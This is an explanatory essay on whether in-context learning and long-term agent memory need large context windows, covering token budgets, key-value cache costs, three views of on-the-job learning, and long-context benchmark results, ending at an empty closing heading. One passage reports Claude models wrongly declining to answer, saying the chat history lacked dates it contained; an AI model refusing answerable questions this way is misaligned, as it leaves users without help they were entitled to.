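# Whether in-context learning and long-term agent memory depend on context-window size

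## What a context window holds

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, computes a continuation of the text it is given. Its context window is the largest amount of text it can take into account at one time, counting both the text it receives and the text it writes in reply. In 2020 the window of a leading model held about three pages. By late 2026 the leading models had windows about five hundred times larger, enough for several novels. People use the extra room to show a model hundreds of worked examples, give it long instructions, and let it draw on records of its earlier work, and many of them conclude that the resulting gains need long windows. Whether they are right depends on what fills a window and on what "need" means.

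A context window is measured in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a long word, a punctuation mark or a space. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives an average of about four characters per token, and 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. Model makers use different tokenizers, and the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that two documents with the same word count can take up different amounts of a window.

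### Every call starts from the weights and the prompt

A model's training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people use it. In each call, an application sends a prompt and the model writes a reply, which doesn't change the weights. A chatbot seems to remember earlier messages only because the application resends the whole conversation with each new one. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* therefore compares the window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Raschka writes that text outside the current request is unavailable unless an application stores it and brings it back.

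A context window holds both the prompt and the reply. In Raschka's example, an application reserves 1,500 tokens of a model's 8,192-token window for the reply, which leaves 6,692 for everything else. OpenAI's model specification, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

Systems differ in how they handle material that exceeds the context window. Anthropic's API rejects a prompt that is too long and stops a reply that reaches the limit. Chat applications may instead drop the oldest messages. Some software cuts the input without warning. In January 2025, the programmer Simon Willison gave a model with a million-token window about 63,000 tokens of code and asked for a description, but the answer seemed to cover only the last file (*20 posts tagged “long-context”*). Ollama, the program running the model on his computer, had a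 default limit of 2,048 tokens and had discarded the rest.

### What competes for the room

Very little of a typical prompt comes from the user. Anthropic's *Erkunden Sie das Kontextfenster* ("Explore the context window") simulates a session with Claude Code, an agent that reads and edits software, and assigns a token count to each item. Before the user types anything, the window already contains 7,850 tokens:

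- 4,200 of general instructions, the system prompt
- 1,800 of conventions for the project and 320 of the user's standing preferences
- 680 of notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions
- 850 of smaller items, among them the names of the available tools

The user's request, to fix a login bug, takes 45 tokens. The agent then reads four files (6,900 tokens), searches the code, explains the fault, edits two files and runs the tests. When it reports success, the total is about 19,700 tokens. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, that reasoning also counts. Anthropic's current models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the window by default, whereas many older ones discarded it to save space.

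In-context learning enters this budget as demonstrations, worked examples that show the model an input together with its answer. The model does the task better because of them, with no change to its weights. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, write the ordinary case as

y′ = LLM(x′ | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)),

where x′ is the new question, y′ the model's answer, and each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) a demonstration. In a reasoning demonstration each pair becomes a triple (xᵢ, Cᵢ, yᵢ), with Cᵢ the written steps that lead from question to answer, and the model writes out steps of its own before answering. All n demonstrations sit in the window together with the question.

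An elaborate prompt contains directions instead of examples. These include rules, definitions, exceptions, the required format and descriptions of tools. The project conventions in the Claude Code session are a modest case, at 1,800 tokens. Such directions take up room on every call, even when the question doesn't involve them. An application can avoid some of this. For example, Claude Code by default lists only the tools' names, which take up 120 tokens, and loads a full description when a task requires it.

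Long-term memory is information from earlier work or conversations that remains available after it has left the window. It can be stored in a file or database without using any tokens, and it takes up space in the window only when the application puts some of it into a prompt. The number of tokens it then uses depends heavily on its form. The bug fix added about 11,800 tokens to the session, so an agent that carried forward the full record of every such repair would fill a million-token window after about 85 of them. The agent's notes from its earlier sessions took 680 tokens. Whether notes that short preserve what later work requires is an empirical question.

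### How many demonstrations fit

For demonstrations the arithmetic is simple:

number of demonstrations = (window − everything else) ÷ tokens per demonstration

In Banking-77, a widely used test, a model must sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories, such as "lost or stolen card". Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) report in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* that the test has 10,003 training examples, averaging 27.4 tokens each, including the question and its label. If nothing else needed room, a 4,000-token window would hold roughly 150 examples, about two per category, and a 128,000-token window would hold about 4,700. All 10,003 take up about 274,000 tokens, a little over a quarter of the million-token windows now common.

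Reserving 1,000 tokens for the instructions, question and answer uses a quarter of the 4,000-token window but less than one percent of the larger one. An agent such as Claude Code could not use the smaller window, since its system prompt alone is longer than 4,000 tokens.

Banking-77 is also an easy case because its examples are so short. SAMSum, another dataset that Bertsch and colleagues used, pairs chat conversations with summaries and averages 168 tokens per example. Reasoning demonstrations are longer still, and a single one from the geometry problems that Chung and colleagues studied can be roughly 820 tokens, about 30 times the length of a Banking-77 example. The table shows how many demonstrations fit if they take up the whole window.

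| Demonstration | Tokens each | Window of 4,000 | Window of 128,000 | Window of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer's question with its label | 27 | 146 | 4,671 | all 10,003 |
| Chat conversation with its summary | 168 | 23 | 762 | 5,955 |
| Geometry problem with its worked solution | about 820 | 4 | about 155 | about 1,200 |

The full SAMSum training set has 14,732 examples and would need almost 2.5 million tokens. Chung and colleagues used at most 128 reasoning demonstrations, in prompts of up to 131,000 tokens. "Many examples" therefore means thousands in one line of research and about a hundred in another, at the same window size.

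### Why long inputs cost money, memory and time

A longer text takes more computation to process, even if it fits in the window. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each token with the tokens before it and draws information from the relevant ones. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so going from 4,000 tokens to 8,000 roughly quadruples it, and going from 4,000 to 128,000 multiplies it by about a thousand. Raschka notes that other parts of the model's work grow only in proportion to length, so total computation rises less steeply.

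To avoid repeating all this for every word of the reply, the model stores two sets of numbers for each token it has processed: keys, which later tokens match against, and values, which carry the information that a match passes on. This store is the key-value cache. For a single request, Raschka's formula for its size in bytes comes to

2 × layers × tokens × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

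A model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about 131,000 bytes of cache per token. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up about 17 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights if it has eight billion parameters. At a million tokens, it takes up 131 gigabytes. Each user's request needs its own cache, whereas all requests can share the weights, so long prompts reduce the number of people one machine can serve at once.

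The delay is easy to notice on modest hardware. In a test Willison relays, a small model on a desktop Apple computer took 350 seconds to process a 120,000-token prompt before it began answering.

Conversations add to the expense because each call sends the history again. If a conversation grows by 500 tokens per turn, the hundredth call contains 50,000 tokens, but all hundred calls total about 2.5 million. Prompt caching avoids much of the repeated computation. The provider keeps the key-value cache for the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with the same text. The text must match from the start because each token's cached values depend on all the tokens before it. Caching therefore works well for a fixed set of demonstrations at the start of the prompt, but not for a set chosen anew for each question.

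Caching makes it much less expensive to send the same text repeatedly. Anthropic lists *Claude Fable 5.2* at $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. At those rates, sending the whole Banking-77 training set with a question costs about $2.20 the first time, excluding any charge for storing it, and between five and six cents for each question after that. Caching doesn't save space in the window, because Anthropic counts cached text toward it like any other text.

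### From 2,048 tokens to a million

GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made learning from examples in the prompt widely known in 2020, had a window of 2,048 tokens, enough for 74 Banking-77 examples, or fewer than one for each kind of question. Some developers had little more room two years later. Steven Johnson, who worked on Google's research assistant NotebookLM, recalled in a remark quoted by Willison that his team could fit about 1,500 words in the window in the summer of 2022. By November 2024, the team could fit 1.5 million words.

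Most of the growth in context windows came within a few months. Meta's Llama 2 had a window of about 4,000 tokens in 2023, and Bertsch and colleagues ran some of their experiments on versions that other researchers had extended to 32,000 and 80,000. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 reached 200,000 by the end of that year. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720 tokens of input, and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, accepted 1,048,576 when Willison tried it in March 2024. Google later offered Gemini 1.5 Pro with a two-million-token window, enough for 19 hours of audio according to Google Cloud's *Long context*.

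Context windows have since both grown and shrunk. Meta advertised ten million tokens for Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which took just over a million, but its later GPT-5.2 took 400,000, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. By late 2026 the three big American makers had settled near one million. Anthropic gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2 and most of its other current models, OpenAI gives 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives "up to 1M". Independent listings give similar figures for two newer models, with 1,050,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November (TrustList, *GPT-6.2 Astra*), and 1,048,576 for Gemini 4 Carbon (AI Toolbox, 2026).

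The size of an advertised context window depends partly on engineering limits and partly on what the company decides to sell. When Anthropic announced the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said all three could accept more than a million tokens, but it launched them with windows of 200,000. It made the million-token window more widely available in August 2025, at a higher price for long prompts, and dropped the surcharge for two of its models in March 2026, as Willison recorded at the time. OpenAI still doubles its input price once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The window is also only the maximum input a model accepts. Its effective length, the length at which it still does a given task well, is often shorter.

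### What "depends on window size" can mean

The claim that in-context learning or agent memory depends on window size may mean that the gain is impossible without a long window. The arithmetic above does not establish this. GPT-3's window could not hold one example of each of the 77 kinds of banking question, but an application could have searched the 10,003 stored examples for the few dozen closest to each new question and sent only those. The claim is true for a task only if no such method matches the long prompt's accuracy within a short window.

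A weaker claim is that the gain grows with the length of the prompt. Experiments can test this by keeping the model fixed and varying the number of demonstrations or the amount of history. The gain may level off, and if accuracy on a task stops rising at 20,000 tokens, a million-token window adds nothing for that task. Growth alone does not establish why a longer prompt helps. The model may be combining information from many examples, or relying on a few relevant ones that a larger set is more likely to contain.

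A long window may also be one of several ways to get the same gain. Alternatives include retrieving a few stored items that match the current question, fine-tuning the model on the examples, and having an agent keep short notes in place of its full record. If so, the choice depends on price, delay, engineering effort and the errors each method introduces, since a search can miss the right example and a note can omit a detail that later matters. Testing this requires comparing the methods when all of them have access to the same stored material.

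Much of the confusion comes from conflating how much a model must read at once with how much must be stored. With retrieval on Banking-77, storage stays at 274,000 tokens, but each prompt may need only a few thousand. An experiment in which accuracy rises from ten demonstrations to a thousand supports the claim that more demonstrations help. It can show that a long window was necessary only if it also tests a short prompt with examples selected from the same thousand, though people often cite results without this comparison as proof.

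## Three views of what limits learning and memory

In *Dario Amodei* (2026), a podcast interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dwarkesh Patel said that his video editors improve for months as they learn what he and his audience like. He asked when a model would pick up the same skill on the job. There are three common explanations for why models fall short of this. The length view is that a model cannot read enough at once to take in six months of work. The selection view is that it reads too much of the wrong material, and would still do so with a larger window. The weights view is that no amount of reading produces this kind of skill, and the model itself has to change. Few people hold one of these views and reject the others outright, but each implies a different answer to whether learning and memory need long windows.

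### The length view

1. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so whatever it learns about a particular job must come from the text it reads.
2. Models do learn from that text, and more examples or a longer record give them more to learn from.
3. Nobody knows beforehand which example or old remark a later task will turn on, so any selection or summary may leave it out.
4. Model makers can lengthen windows by engineering, without a scientific breakthrough.

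So window length is the main limit on what a model can learn while in use, and lengthening the window is the most direct way to raise that limit.

Dario Amodei argues for most of this. He places in-context learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning, and told Patel that it resembles learning on the job but is "a little weaker and a little short term". He noted that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. His main example is programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into the context window. Patel objected that programming is a special case because the code is a written memory of the work. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding his point, since everything the engineer had to learn was there to read. That seems right for code. For video editing, he expects the model to assemble the record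 itself by going through earlier interviews, past edits and viewers' comments, and by questioning Patel and his staff. It is less clear whether that record would contain what a good editor knows.

Research on demonstrations supports the premise about selection. When windows held a few thousand tokens, researchers spent much of their effort picking the best few examples. In *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models*, Baek and colleagues (2024) found that careful selection seldom beat a random draw in much longer prompts. A fixed random set also has the advantage that it can be cached. They concluded that the task had shifted to "collecting sufficient examples to fill the context window", but their findings don't fully support filling it, because performance levelled off as examples accumulated and began to fall as the prompt neared the limit.

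The context window needed to hold a record of someone's job depends mostly on whether the record consists of words or screenshots. *The huge potential implications of long context inference* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that screenshots taken twice per second, at 250 tokens each, use a million tokens in about half an hour. The words a person reads and thinks come to only about 100,000 tokens per working day. At those rates, six months of an editor's work (125 days of eight hours) would take 12.5 million tokens as words and 1.8 billion as screenshots. BusinessGhana's *Sam Altman's goal for ChatGPT to remember your whole life* quotes OpenAI's chief executive describing his ideal as a "very tiny reasoning model with a trillion tokens of context" that contains everything a person has ever read, written or looked at. A trillion tokens would hold about 63 years of uninterrupted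 screenshots, so he may have meant this literally.

Some people doubt that text can convey tacit knowledge, which people have but find hard to put into words. Epoch AI concedes that a short summary loses much of it. But a far larger context window could hold a far more detailed account, and a model could use idle time to rework its records into a more useful form.

The engineering premise has held up worst. Amodei told Patel, "There's nothing preventing longer contexts from working." Developers have to train models on longer texts and then find the memory to serve them. Patel answered that context windows had stayed in roughly the same range since 2023, and that users find models perform worse on very long inputs. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on shorter texts than it later accepts from customers.

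But solving an engineering problem can be very expensive. At the 131,000 bytes per token calculated earlier, the key-value cache for the editor's six months would take up about 1.6 terabytes as words and 236 terabytes as screenshots, for one user. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind held back a ten-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro because of its cost. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that context windows were growing thirtyfold each year, but the leading ones are still near one million tokens.

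### The selection view

1. As the text in a window grows, a model gets worse at finding and using any one item in it.
2. Irrelevant, mistaken or contradictory text leads to worse answers even when the window has plenty of room.
3. Each step of a task needs only a small part of what an agent has seen, and the rest can stay in files or databases.
4. The agent, or the software around it, can find the right part when it needs it.

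In this view, performance depends mainly on how well a system chooses what to put in the context window, and the system still has to choose when the window is longer.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), a guide by the company's applied AI team, rests on this argument. The team writes that a model has an "attention budget" and that every added token uses up some of it. They give two reasons. First, the number of comparisons attention makes grows steeply as the context gets longer, though this alone shows only that computation rises. Second, short training texts are more common than long ones, so models get less practice at connecting distant passages. The second reason could explain a loss of accuracy, but it is close to Amodei's own explanation, and it implies that training on longer texts would help. The team describes the decline as gradual.

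Anthropic advises finding the "smallest possible set of high-signal tokens" that makes the desired result likely. For demonstrations, it recommends a few varied, typical examples instead of a long list of special cases, which is nearly the opposite of what Baek and colleagues recommend. For records, it recommends that the agent keep file paths, links and notes, and open the material itself only when a step requires it. An agent that played Pokémon kept maps, running tallies and notes on tactics over thousands of steps, and continued from them after a reset cleared its window. Anthropic admits that searching during the task is slower than having the material already loaded, and that a badly guided agent wastes its window on dead ends. It still advises against waiting for larger windows, because it expects irrelevant text to do harm in windows of every size for the foreseeable future.

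The technology writer Drew Breunig, in *Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (2025), supplies the cases behind the premise about harmful text. He names four kinds of failure:

- Poisoning: an error enters the record and the model keeps relying on it. When Google's Gemini 2.5 played Pokémon, false statements about the game got into its list of goals, and it pursued impossible ones.
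- Distraction: a long history outweighs what the model learned in training. Once the same agent's context had grown well past 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans.
- Confusion: the model uses text it should ignore. A small model failed a query when its prompt described 46 tools and succeeded with 19, although even the longer prompt fit easily in its window.
- Clash: parts of the context contradict each other. Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce split the details of test questions across several messages, and scores fell by 39% on average. Breunig blames the model's own premature answers, which stayed in the conversation.

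Only distraction depends mainly on length. A false goal or a wrong early answer can also do harm in a short prompt, so these cases are better evidence for removing errors from the record than for keeping it short. Breunig also acknowledges that very long windows are useful for summarizing and looking up facts, and that larger models are getting better at ignoring irrelevant material.

On the selection view, an agent doesn't need to know in advance what will matter, because it can store everything and choose what to use once it has a question to answer. Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, explains that this requires keeping the original record, because rare details drop out each time an agent summarizes its history. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly survives the first summary but is gone by the third. Du therefore recommends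 supplementing the context window with an external store of raw records.

Finding the right record is still hard. To answer a user who asks "Why did that crash?", an agent may need a log from two sessions ago, and a search for text that resembles the question may well miss it. Much therefore depends on whether the agent can find what it needs, and developers increasingly leave that to the model. InfoQ's *Context Language Models* (2026) describes work at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington on models that edit their own context instead of relying on fixed rules for summarizing and retrieval.

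### The weights view

1. Skill consists largely of small adjustments, and of concepts that build on one another, and written accounts convey both poorly.
2. A model with fixed weights comes to its notes with the same abilities on every call, so the notes can inform it but cannot make it better at understanding them.
3. People become skilled because practice changes their brains, and the nearest equivalent in a model is a change to its weights.

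If so, neither a longer window nor better-chosen notes can replace further training.

Patel himself made the best-known version of this case in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until her first mistake, then sending her away and writing instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns the instrument this way, however good the instructions become. He argues that users can teach a model only this way. In June 2025, he forecast an even chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily as a person does.

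Not all the experiences he reports support changing the weights. When he writes an essay with a model, its suggestions are bad for the first four paragraphs and then start to improve, because its context now includes his corrections. This adjustment to his style is lost when the session ends. Claude Code once undid an improvement that had taken effort to work out, because the session summary left out the reason for it. A longer window or fuller notes might have prevented both losses. His argument for changing the weights rests on the saxophone example, which is an analogy with a physical skill.

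In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Steven Byrnes (2026) reserves the term "real" continual learning for systems with a rule that permanently changes their weights, so that they grow more competent the longer they run. His examples include the game-playing program AlphaZero and the human brain. In the discussion under the post, he imagines training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, and says that nobody has tried the experiment.

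His reason is that a model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To understand eigenvectors, for example, a reader must first learn what a matrix is and then how matrix multiplication works. A person can spend weeks on each step, but the model has to work through all of them in a single pass, and then do it again for the next token.

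A commenter replied that written reasoning gets around this limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so later computation can start from a conclusion reached at the last layer. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices, and the key-value cache for that passage would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. Byrnes answered that the model would still have to understand the explanation in a single pass, as it would another page of the textbook. The commenter agreed that current models would fail, but thought that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach later models to write explanations that work. Neither side had experimental evidence.

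Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reaches a similar position for a different reason. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He and Javed, who have started a company to build agents that never stop learning, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations always need updating. This is a good reason for agents to keep learning after release, but it doesn't establish where they must store what they learn, since they can also update their notes.

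Changing a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports some evidence that the problem is worse in larger language models. Sutton calls it "totally curable", and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites recent work in which much of the seemingly lost knowledge survives inside the model.

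Other critics doubt that the lack of such learning matters as much as Patel thinks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast that on most useful tasks other problems hold models back, such as being bad agents or getting confused. He also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would fix Patel's transcript problems. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests training models to write and understand good notes, with a penalty for length, and then keeping the weights fixed during use. Its author had not yet tried this.

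### What all three accept

Nobody in the debate denies that models learn within a session, that they forget the session unless something preserves it, or that summaries lose details. Amodei and Epoch AI, who favor longer windows, acknowledge that models can do worse on very long inputs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, the window and outside stores among the places where an agent can keep lasting information, and one agent can use them all. Anthropic pursues all three approaches. Its engineers advise customers to keep prompts concise, while its chief executive talks of longer windows and of models that learn on the job.

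Part of the disagreement is about what "continual learning" means. Epoch AI uses the term for any model that keeps acting on new information, wherever that information is stored, while Byrnes counts only changes to the weights. By his definition, a model with perfect notes would have learned nothing, even if it did every later task as well as a model trained on the same experience. The practical test is how well the system does the later task.

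### Where they disagree about facts

It is unclear why models do worse on long inputs. If the cause is too little training on long texts, accuracy should improve as developers train on more of them, which would support the length view. If newer models with the same nominal window still lose accuracy as irrelevant text accumulates, the selection view is right that a larger window alone won't help.

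Another question is whether a few well-chosen items can work as well as the whole collection they come from. The answer may well depend on the task. Search works well for a question that depends on one old remark, but a judgment based on hundreds of scattered details may require the model to read them together.

The weights view also raises the question of whether a model can acquire an ability from text in its context that its training did not give it. Strong evidence that it can't would be a model that fails with both the complete record and the best available notes, but succeeds after fine-tuning on the same material. Failure with a short summary would not show this, because the summary may have left out necessary information.

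## How much of a long window models can use

A larger context window helps little on a task if the model's effective length for that task is shorter than its current window. Effective length varies by task, and models have improved so fast that some of the best-known findings about it are out of date.

### Four kinds of test

Suppose a tool library keeps its records in one very long file. The file contains 200 loans, each with a borrower, a tool and a fee, scattered among thousands of unrelated messages. A tester could ask a model about:

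- one planted fact: who borrowed the ladder, if only one entry mentions a ladder?
- one of several similar facts: Ana borrowed the drill eight times, so what did she pay the third time?
- facts in combination: which tool went to the member who lives on Mill Lane, if the addresses are in another part of the file?
- the whole input: what do all the fees add up to?

If a model reads any single entry correctly 99% of the time, it answers the ladder question correctly 99% of the time. The total is right only if all 200 entries are right, and 0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.13, so the model gets the total wrong in 87% of attempts. If its reliability per entry rises to 99.9%, it gets the total right 82% of the time, although its score on the ladder question rises by less than one percentage point. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real errors are not, and it ignores the difficulty of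 adding 200 numbers. Even so, a nearly perfect score on the first kind of question is weak evidence that a model can answer the last kind.

Researchers call the first kind a needle-in-a-haystack test, because they hide one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) points out that the question and the hidden sentence usually share words, so a model can succeed by matching them. A variant called NoLiMa removes the shared words. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, but the text says only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. To answer, the model must know that the museum is in Helsinki and infer that Yuki has been there. Scores on such questions fall considerably as the text grows.

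The usual test of whether a model can tell similar facts apart is MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The model reads a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, and must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third. OpenAI's hardest version has eight of these requests.

GraphWalks comes closest to testing reasoning over the whole input. The prompt lists links between points that have random-looking names. In the search version, the model starts at one point and follows links outward step by step, so an early mistake carries into the later steps. In an easier version, the model only has to name a point's "parents", the points that link directly to it. The score reflects how many of the correct points the model names and how many of its answers are correct. One serious drawback, which Chroma also notes, is that a longer prompt contains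 a larger graph, so a falling score may reflect a harder problem as well as a longer text.

### The missing middle

The best-known result in this field comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when the document was near the beginning or end and lowest when it was in the middle. They also had models look up a value in a long list of paired codes. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), a later study of questions that require several documents, none of the models used information equally well from every position.

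The pattern changed in later tests. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens, with the needle at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best with the most recent text. In long inputs, many of them found a needle in the middle more often than one at the start, whereas a symmetrical dip would have made the middle harder. In 2025, Chroma tested newer models with the needle at eleven positions and found no notable difference between positions.

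That result covers only a single planted sentence. Chroma also asked models to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one odd word among them, such as "apples" among repetitions of "apple". The models placed the odd word correctly most often when it came early. So position can still matter, but the 2023 curve doesn't reliably predict where a current model will miss something.

### The same problem in a longer prompt

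Two studies from 2025 tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by keeping the problem fixed and adding text around it. In one, Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and models from the Qwen3 family, at eight lengths up to each model's maximum. Chroma makes a database for retrieval, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published the code for its experiments.

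Accuracy fell as prompts got longer in every experiment, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the text. One question asked for the best writing advice the user had received from a college classmate, and the correct sentence recommended writing every week. Chroma then added similar sentences that didn't answer the question, such as advice from a college professor or a high school classmate. One of these reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the reductions grew with prompt length. Accuracy also fell faster when the correct sentence was worded less like the question. The models answered the same questions well when the prompts were short, so the questions themselves were not too hard.

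Chroma's most practical experiment used 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Models answered after reading either about 113,000 tokens of history or only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model family did significantly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised scores in both conditions but left a gap.

Claude models had the widest gap, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. In the writing-advice test, GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. Both fail the user, but better calibration about when to decline might fix the first kind of failure even if the models read no better. The 300-token prompts were also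 built from labels that marked where the answer was, so they show the benefit of perfect selection, and a real search will often do worse.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether longer input makes a model do worse even when it has no trouble finding the right text. They took short problems and inserted filler between the information and the question. The problems covered school arithmetic, multiple-choice knowledge, programming and a very simple task in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds three of them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word to check that it could find everything.

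The main tests used two small models with downloadable weights, Llama 3.1 8B (a 128,000-token window) and Mistral 7B (32,000). When essays were used as filler to lengthen the prompt to 30,000 tokens, Llama could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in solving them was 24.2 points lower than with short prompts. Much of the loss appeared at much shorter lengths. On the addition task, Llama's accuracy fell 59 points from a baseline of 96% within about 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8 points.

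Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces, since essays might distract a model. The losses were generally smaller, but they remained. In one example, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly wrote that x2 was 100, but a few lines later wrote that the value of x2 was unknown.

Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The model then had the same usable text as in the short prompt, and only the distance between the two parts differed. The table gives accuracy without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

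| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, masked filler | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School arithmetic | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

The evidence that length alone does harm is strong for these two models but much weaker for the larger models in the same paper, which Du and colleagues tested with blank spaces only. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors on the addition task at any length. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 80.8% on school arithmetic but lost only one point on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Gemini improved on arithmetic, from 83.2% to 89.4%.

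The paper also proposes a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant passages from the long prompt, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only those passages. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's score on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. Some of that gain is unrelated to length, since the same procedure added almost six points when there was no filler. GPT-4o gained at most four points on questions about sets of documents, and the gain was roughly as large at 4,000 tokens as at 128,000. The remedy still requires a model to read the long text once to find the passages.

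### Scores in autumn 2026

Published scores can hide a decline if they cover only shorter contexts. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, explains that GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on MRCR because its results ended at 256,000 tokens. The decline became visible when OpenAI extended the range to a million tokens with GPT-5.4. BestHub's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* repeats a comparison Anthropic made around the same time, in which GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% at a million tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%.

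By September, the best model had nearly solved this test. OpenAI reports that, with eight similar requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to 1 million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8% in the same ranges. Willison said OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the persistent problems of long context.

In a long window, searching through several steps is harder than finding direct links. On the search version of GraphWalks, which requires following links through several steps, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On the parents version, which requires finding only direct links, it scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Agentpedia takes these figures from the system card, a technical report on a model's testing, that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

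GPT-5.5, an older model, scores very differently across long-context tasks, and judging it by its one-needle score alone would badly overestimate it. CodingFleet reports 96% at a million tokens with one needle, 74% on MRCR with eight similar requests, and 45.4% on GraphWalks search. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists the same figure for the search.

The table lists scores at or near a million tokens. MRCR scores are percentages, and GraphWalks scores are on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenAI's MRCR scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra cover prompts of 512,000 tokens or more.

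| Model | MRCR, eight similar requests | GraphWalks, search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 79.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | – |

Gaps in the table make the newest models hard to rank. OpenAI's September comparison leaves the MRCR entries for Claude and Gemini blank. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from the same month, has only one test, ProgramBench, under "Long context". Models with downloadable weights have improved too. LLM Stats' *MRCR 1M* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 83.5% at a million tokens, though it may use a different version of the test.

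Opper's listing for GPT-6 Astra includes an independent score of 81% for long-context reasoning, well below the model's MRCR results. But the questions may be hard at any length, and only testing the model on a short version of them could show how much the length lowers its score.

Not all of the older findings still hold. At the start of 2026, nearly every model lost track of similar items in very long prompts, but GPT-6 Astra mostly does not. Scores for multi-step search still fall between 256,000 and a million tokens, at least for Mythos 5, although the graph being searched also gets larger. Whether length alone still harms the newest models' performance is unknown, because Du and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier and the newest models Chroma tested were from mid-2025.

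### Why accuracy falls

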